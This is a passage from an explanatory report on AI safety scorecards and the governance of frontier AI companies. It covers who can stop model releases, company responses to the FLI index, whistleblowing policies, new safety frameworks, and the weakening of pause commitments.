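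Anthropic does have one rule that OpenAI lacks. When a comparison of its model's risks with those of competitors' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the CEO and the officer need the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This lets people outside management stop a release, as on the fifth rung, but only when the company relies on that argument.

The evidence for July 2026 also includes an allegation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approved giving minors access to AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from the company's integrity staff. The allegation appeared in court filings unsealed in January 2026. A Meta spokesperson called the account inaccurate and accused New Mexico's attorney general, who brought the case, of cherry-picking documents. A jury later found Meta liable for misleading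 consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children, with $375 million in penalties. Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial, and the verdict, as the Future of Life Institute reports it, does not settle whether Zuckerberg ignored the warnings.

If the allegation is true, it is the clearest override in the evidence sheets discussed here, although it concerned a product feature rather than the release of a new model. FLI staff filed it under safety incidents in the Current Harms domain, where Meta got a D-. The Safety Frameworks and Governance domains have no indicator for a case like this, but a reviewer could still have considered it when grading them, since nothing required the panel to keep the domains separate.

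### Shared evidence

All three scorecards put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they share much of the same work. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited SaferAI with the analysis of the companies' safety frameworks, so the two projects were largely reporting the same findings. A year later FLI left the scoring to its own panel but still used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so the panel made its own judgement from much of the same material. If SaferAI's staff misread a clause about who makes decisions, the mistake could easily reach the panel.

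The overlap with AI Lab Watch is smaller, because the Future of Life Institute used Stein-Perlman's research tracker only for its Existential Safety domain.

Even with no shared staff work, the scorecards would depend on the same company documents. Three careful readers of OpenAI's framework should all find the override clause, and their agreement would be good evidence that it exists, but not of whether anyone has used it.

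### Objections to the panel

A company with a poor grade could object that FLI chose the judges. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, invited the first panel. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. FLI also campaigns, and the 2024 index's evidence on how leaders talk about catastrophic risk included Musk's signature on FLI's letter calling for a pause in AI development.

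The Future of Life Institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. The objection matters more for the severity of the grades than for the findings on who makes decisions at the companies. For example, anyone can check in OpenAI's framework that leadership may reject the advisory group's recommendation.

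The lack of fixed weights is a bigger problem for anyone using the grades to learn about decision power, because a company's overall letter grade could be the same whether the panel cared a great deal about overrides or ignored them. Suppose four reviewers grade Safety Frameworks and one takes a whole letter off OpenAI's grade because of the override. The domain score would fall by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. If all four did the same, OpenAI's overall score would fall from 2.28 to 2.11, which is still a C.

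FLI defends the method because it lets experts emphasize what they think is most critical, but acknowledges that this makes grades less consistent across reviewers and domains. It also concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. The reviewers' written comments make up for some of these weaknesses, and their specific objections to each company's decision procedure are more useful for this report than the grades.

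Another complaint is that the index measures Western habits. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that voluntary self-governance and public disclosure are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so they can judge the companies in context. In 2026 the panel also included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

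The complaint has some merit when it comes to who can stop a release. DeepSeek has no published safety framework and got an F in both domains in July 2026. Yet Chinese law requires security assessments before some AI services launch, and regulators can suspend a service or revoke a licence, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek may therefore face a stronger outside check than some companies with better grades, but that check doesn't require its managers to listen to their own safety staff.

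## How the companies responded

Since 2024 the companies have become more willing to answer FLI's questions. They have been less willing to comment on their grades, and no company quoted in the press coverage has disputed a finding about who can stop a release. Their policies have changed a good deal over the same period, but no company has clearly given its safety staff a veto, and four of the leading companies have weakened their promises to pause.

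### Answering FLI's questions

FLI invites each company to fill in a questionnaire before the panel grades it.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (sent links to public documents), OpenAI (declined) |
| July 2025 | Three of seven, including OpenAI and xAI | The other four |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and one Chinese company | Meta and two Chinese companies |
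| July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral |

The replies to the first questionnaire are in an appendix to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and some are frank. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, seems to have filled in the company's form himself. When FLI asked whether any internal body reviewed decisions to deploy highly capable models, the answer was "Not E's style", presumably referring to Elon Musk. xAI had no safety team yet but was starting interviews, and it promised to write up whistleblower protections soon.

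Zhipu AI had no such review body either. It said it was "not convenient to disclose" whether its board could veto a large deployment. When FLI asked how safety teams could influence the company, Zhipu AI pointed to a committee of its own managers.

The two companies that answered had very little in place to restrain their leaders. Unfortunately, the three with written procedures sent links or declined, though the 2024 form included direct questions about vetoes and they would have had the most to report.

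FLI lowered the transparency grade of companies that did not engage by one step. A step is usually about 0.3 points and there are six domains, so the penalty reduced a company's overall score by about 0.05 points. This could have changed the overall grade only for a company near a grade boundary. Meta missed a D- by 0.05 points, so the penalty may have kept it from that grade if FLI counted a list of links as not engaging.

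Participation later improved, with five companies answering in December 2025. Cumming (2025) called this a win for transparency in an FLI press release, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. The number was still five in July 2026, but Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out after answering every earlier edition.

The companies' responses to the survey are the only change that the index must have caused, since the survey would not exist without it. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the turnout "shows that they care". The companies may also have responded to improve their grades, because answering the survey is one of FLI's 37 indicators.

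### Replies in the press

Chow's October 2024 article on SaferAI's first ratings quotes no company and does not mention whether Chow asked any for comment. Two months later, TIME sought comment on FLI's first index. Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not respond, and the magazine could not reach Zhipu AI.

When SaferAI and FLI published new results on the same day in July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports did not take all of the company's safety efforts into account. The complaint is fair, particularly against SaferAI, which reads only the safety frameworks, but a rule about who can stop a release belongs in a framework. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, acknowledged that Google did some good safety research but said it scored low because it made few solid commitments. Anthropic did not immediately respond.

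Reuters got more replies in December 2025 (Kachwala, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, 2025). Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety and governance as its models became more capable. OpenAI pointed to the frameworks, evaluations and research it shares, and said it tested its models rigorously. xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond.

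Anthropic ranked first each time but didn't comment for any of these three articles. Missing a press deadline is weak evidence of anything, and Anthropic had little reason to dispute rankings it led.

The French company Mistral, which finished last in July 2026, made the most specific objection. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral complained that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so customers can modify the models and add their own safety controls. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is risky.

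Mistral's objection is fair for at least one indicator. FLI rates companies on whether they prevent customers from removing safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. But that indicator can't explain Mistral's overall F. It belongs to the Current Harms domain, where Mistral also got an F, and a C there would have raised its overall score from 0.33 to at most 0.66, which is still an F.

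Mistral also got an F for Safety Frameworks because it has not published a safety framework. A company that releases open weights can still publish one. If anything, open weights make the decision to release a model more important, since the company cannot take them back. Mistral's statement does not say who makes that decision.

The other statements don't address decision power either. OpenAI could hardly deny that its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, because FLI took this from OpenAI's own framework. The reporters may not have asked about it.

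### Whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's press release *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* listed this among the reasons OpenAI had moved up to second place. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggests that OpenAI was responding to press coverage rather than to the index, because it published the policy only after journalists had revealed that it contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

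The index is more likely to have influenced Anthropic. FLI pointed out in July 2025 that Anthropic had not published its policy, and a year later it had. The timing fits, but the change may have had other causes, such as California's new law on disclosing safety information.

Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Tegmark gave Google as an example of progress and mentioned its transparency about its whistleblower policy. But in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published such a policy. It credited Google DeepMind and Meta with smaller steps, such as sharing details in the survey or publishing a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. xAI had not published a whistleblower policy either, more than a year and a half after promising to write up its protections soon.

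The published policies are also weakest on what happens after somebody reports a concern. Even the top-scoring companies scored at or near zero on parts of that process, which covers investigation standards and quality assurance. An employee who reported that leadership had ignored the safety team could therefore have little assurance of a proper investigation. Reviewers found that several companies had not followed their own policies. They criticized Meta most harshly, which was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

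### New safety frameworks

When FLI published its first index, three of the six companies had a safety framework. Meta and xAI have since published theirs. The timing of xAI's framework looks like a success for SaferAI. In October 2024, Campos hoped the company would publish something within six months, and its draft appeared in February 2025.

But both companies had already pledged at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write frameworks, before SaferAI or FLI had graded anyone. xAI also mentioned an upcoming framework in its answers to FLI's first questionnaire, before FLI issued any grades.

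Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul pledge and got poor marks from the scorecards, but neither had published a framework by July 2026, so the pledge and poor marks together were not enough to get a company to publish one.

The law is a more likely explanation for the more recent updates than the scorecards are. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that the leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. OpenAI cited new legal requirements as the reason for its May 2026 governance document, and no company quoted here has credited a scorecard with a change.

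California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they review risk assessments when they decide whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assign responsibility for risks at every level and to have a board committee or an independent body oversee the process. An Illinois law, SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit of compliance.

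Unlike a grade, these laws can make a company's safety commitments legally binding. If a company's framework requires a safety review before release, skipping the review would break California law as well as the company's own rules. But the company writes the framework. OpenAI's lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so doing that would not violate the framework. Companies may also promise less if the law requires them to keep their promises.

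Few of the companies' revisions have strengthened the position of safety staff. OpenAI's override is still in place, and Google DeepMind's framework is now vaguer about who decides. At Anthropic, the CEO now appears to make the final decisions, although some also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* found in December 2025 that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight, and its reviewers made much the same complaint in July 2026.

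### Weaker promises to pause

Pause commitments can bind leadership even where safety staff have no veto. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs:

- **Anthropic** had committed to pausing even if nobody else did. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it has committed only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do.
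- **OpenAI** may adjust its safeguards in light of the risks from other companies' models. It must acknowledge this publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the others.
- **Google DeepMind** has effectively voided the commitments in its earlier versions, in one reviewer's judgement, though these were not strong to begin with.
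- **Meta** has also backslid, according to the same reviewer.

Competition is the main justification in the companies' own rules. Under Anthropic's policy, for instance, the company can defend a decision to go ahead partly by showing that its model adds little to the risk competitors already pose. This is somewhat reasonable, because a company that stops alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead.

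In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these proposals all depend on several well-resourced companies in different countries stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

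FLI's reviewers harshly criticized the retreat. They argued that if each company applies its rules strictly only when the others do, every company can cite the others as its reason for going ahead, which sets off a race to the bottom.

The new conditions also weaken the position of safety staff inside each company. Under an unconditional rule, they only have to show that a model is dangerous and the safeguards are insufficient. The new conditions also require someone to judge what competitors are doing and whether stopping alone would help, and that judgement is likely to fall to leadership. A company with a weaker promise can still pause, as OpenAI did with some of its training in August 2026, but the decision depends more on what leadership wants.

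Leadership can also change a rule shortly before it would apply. According to TIME, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic dropped a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. Campos called this "very bad process", and the change contributed to the fall in Anthropic's SaferAI score in July 2025. Once a rule is dropped, safety staff can't rely on it, so leadership doesn't need to override them.

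Anthropic still loosened its pause commitment seven months after that lower score. By then it had come first in every FLI and SaferAI ranking, so it arguably had the most reputation to lose. FLI's panel nonetheless raised its grade for Anthropic's framework.

OpenAI's framework grade also rose after the company added its clause about other companies' models in April 2025. The reviewers may well have thought that improvements elsewhere outweighed the retreat, but a company watching its grade would have learned that weakening a pause commitment does little to lower it.

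Tegmark told Axios that FLI's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may be right, but he has an interest in thinking so, and outsiders can't check what happens in those discussions. Because the rankings are relative, they put little pressure on the four companies that had all weakened their commitments. In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.
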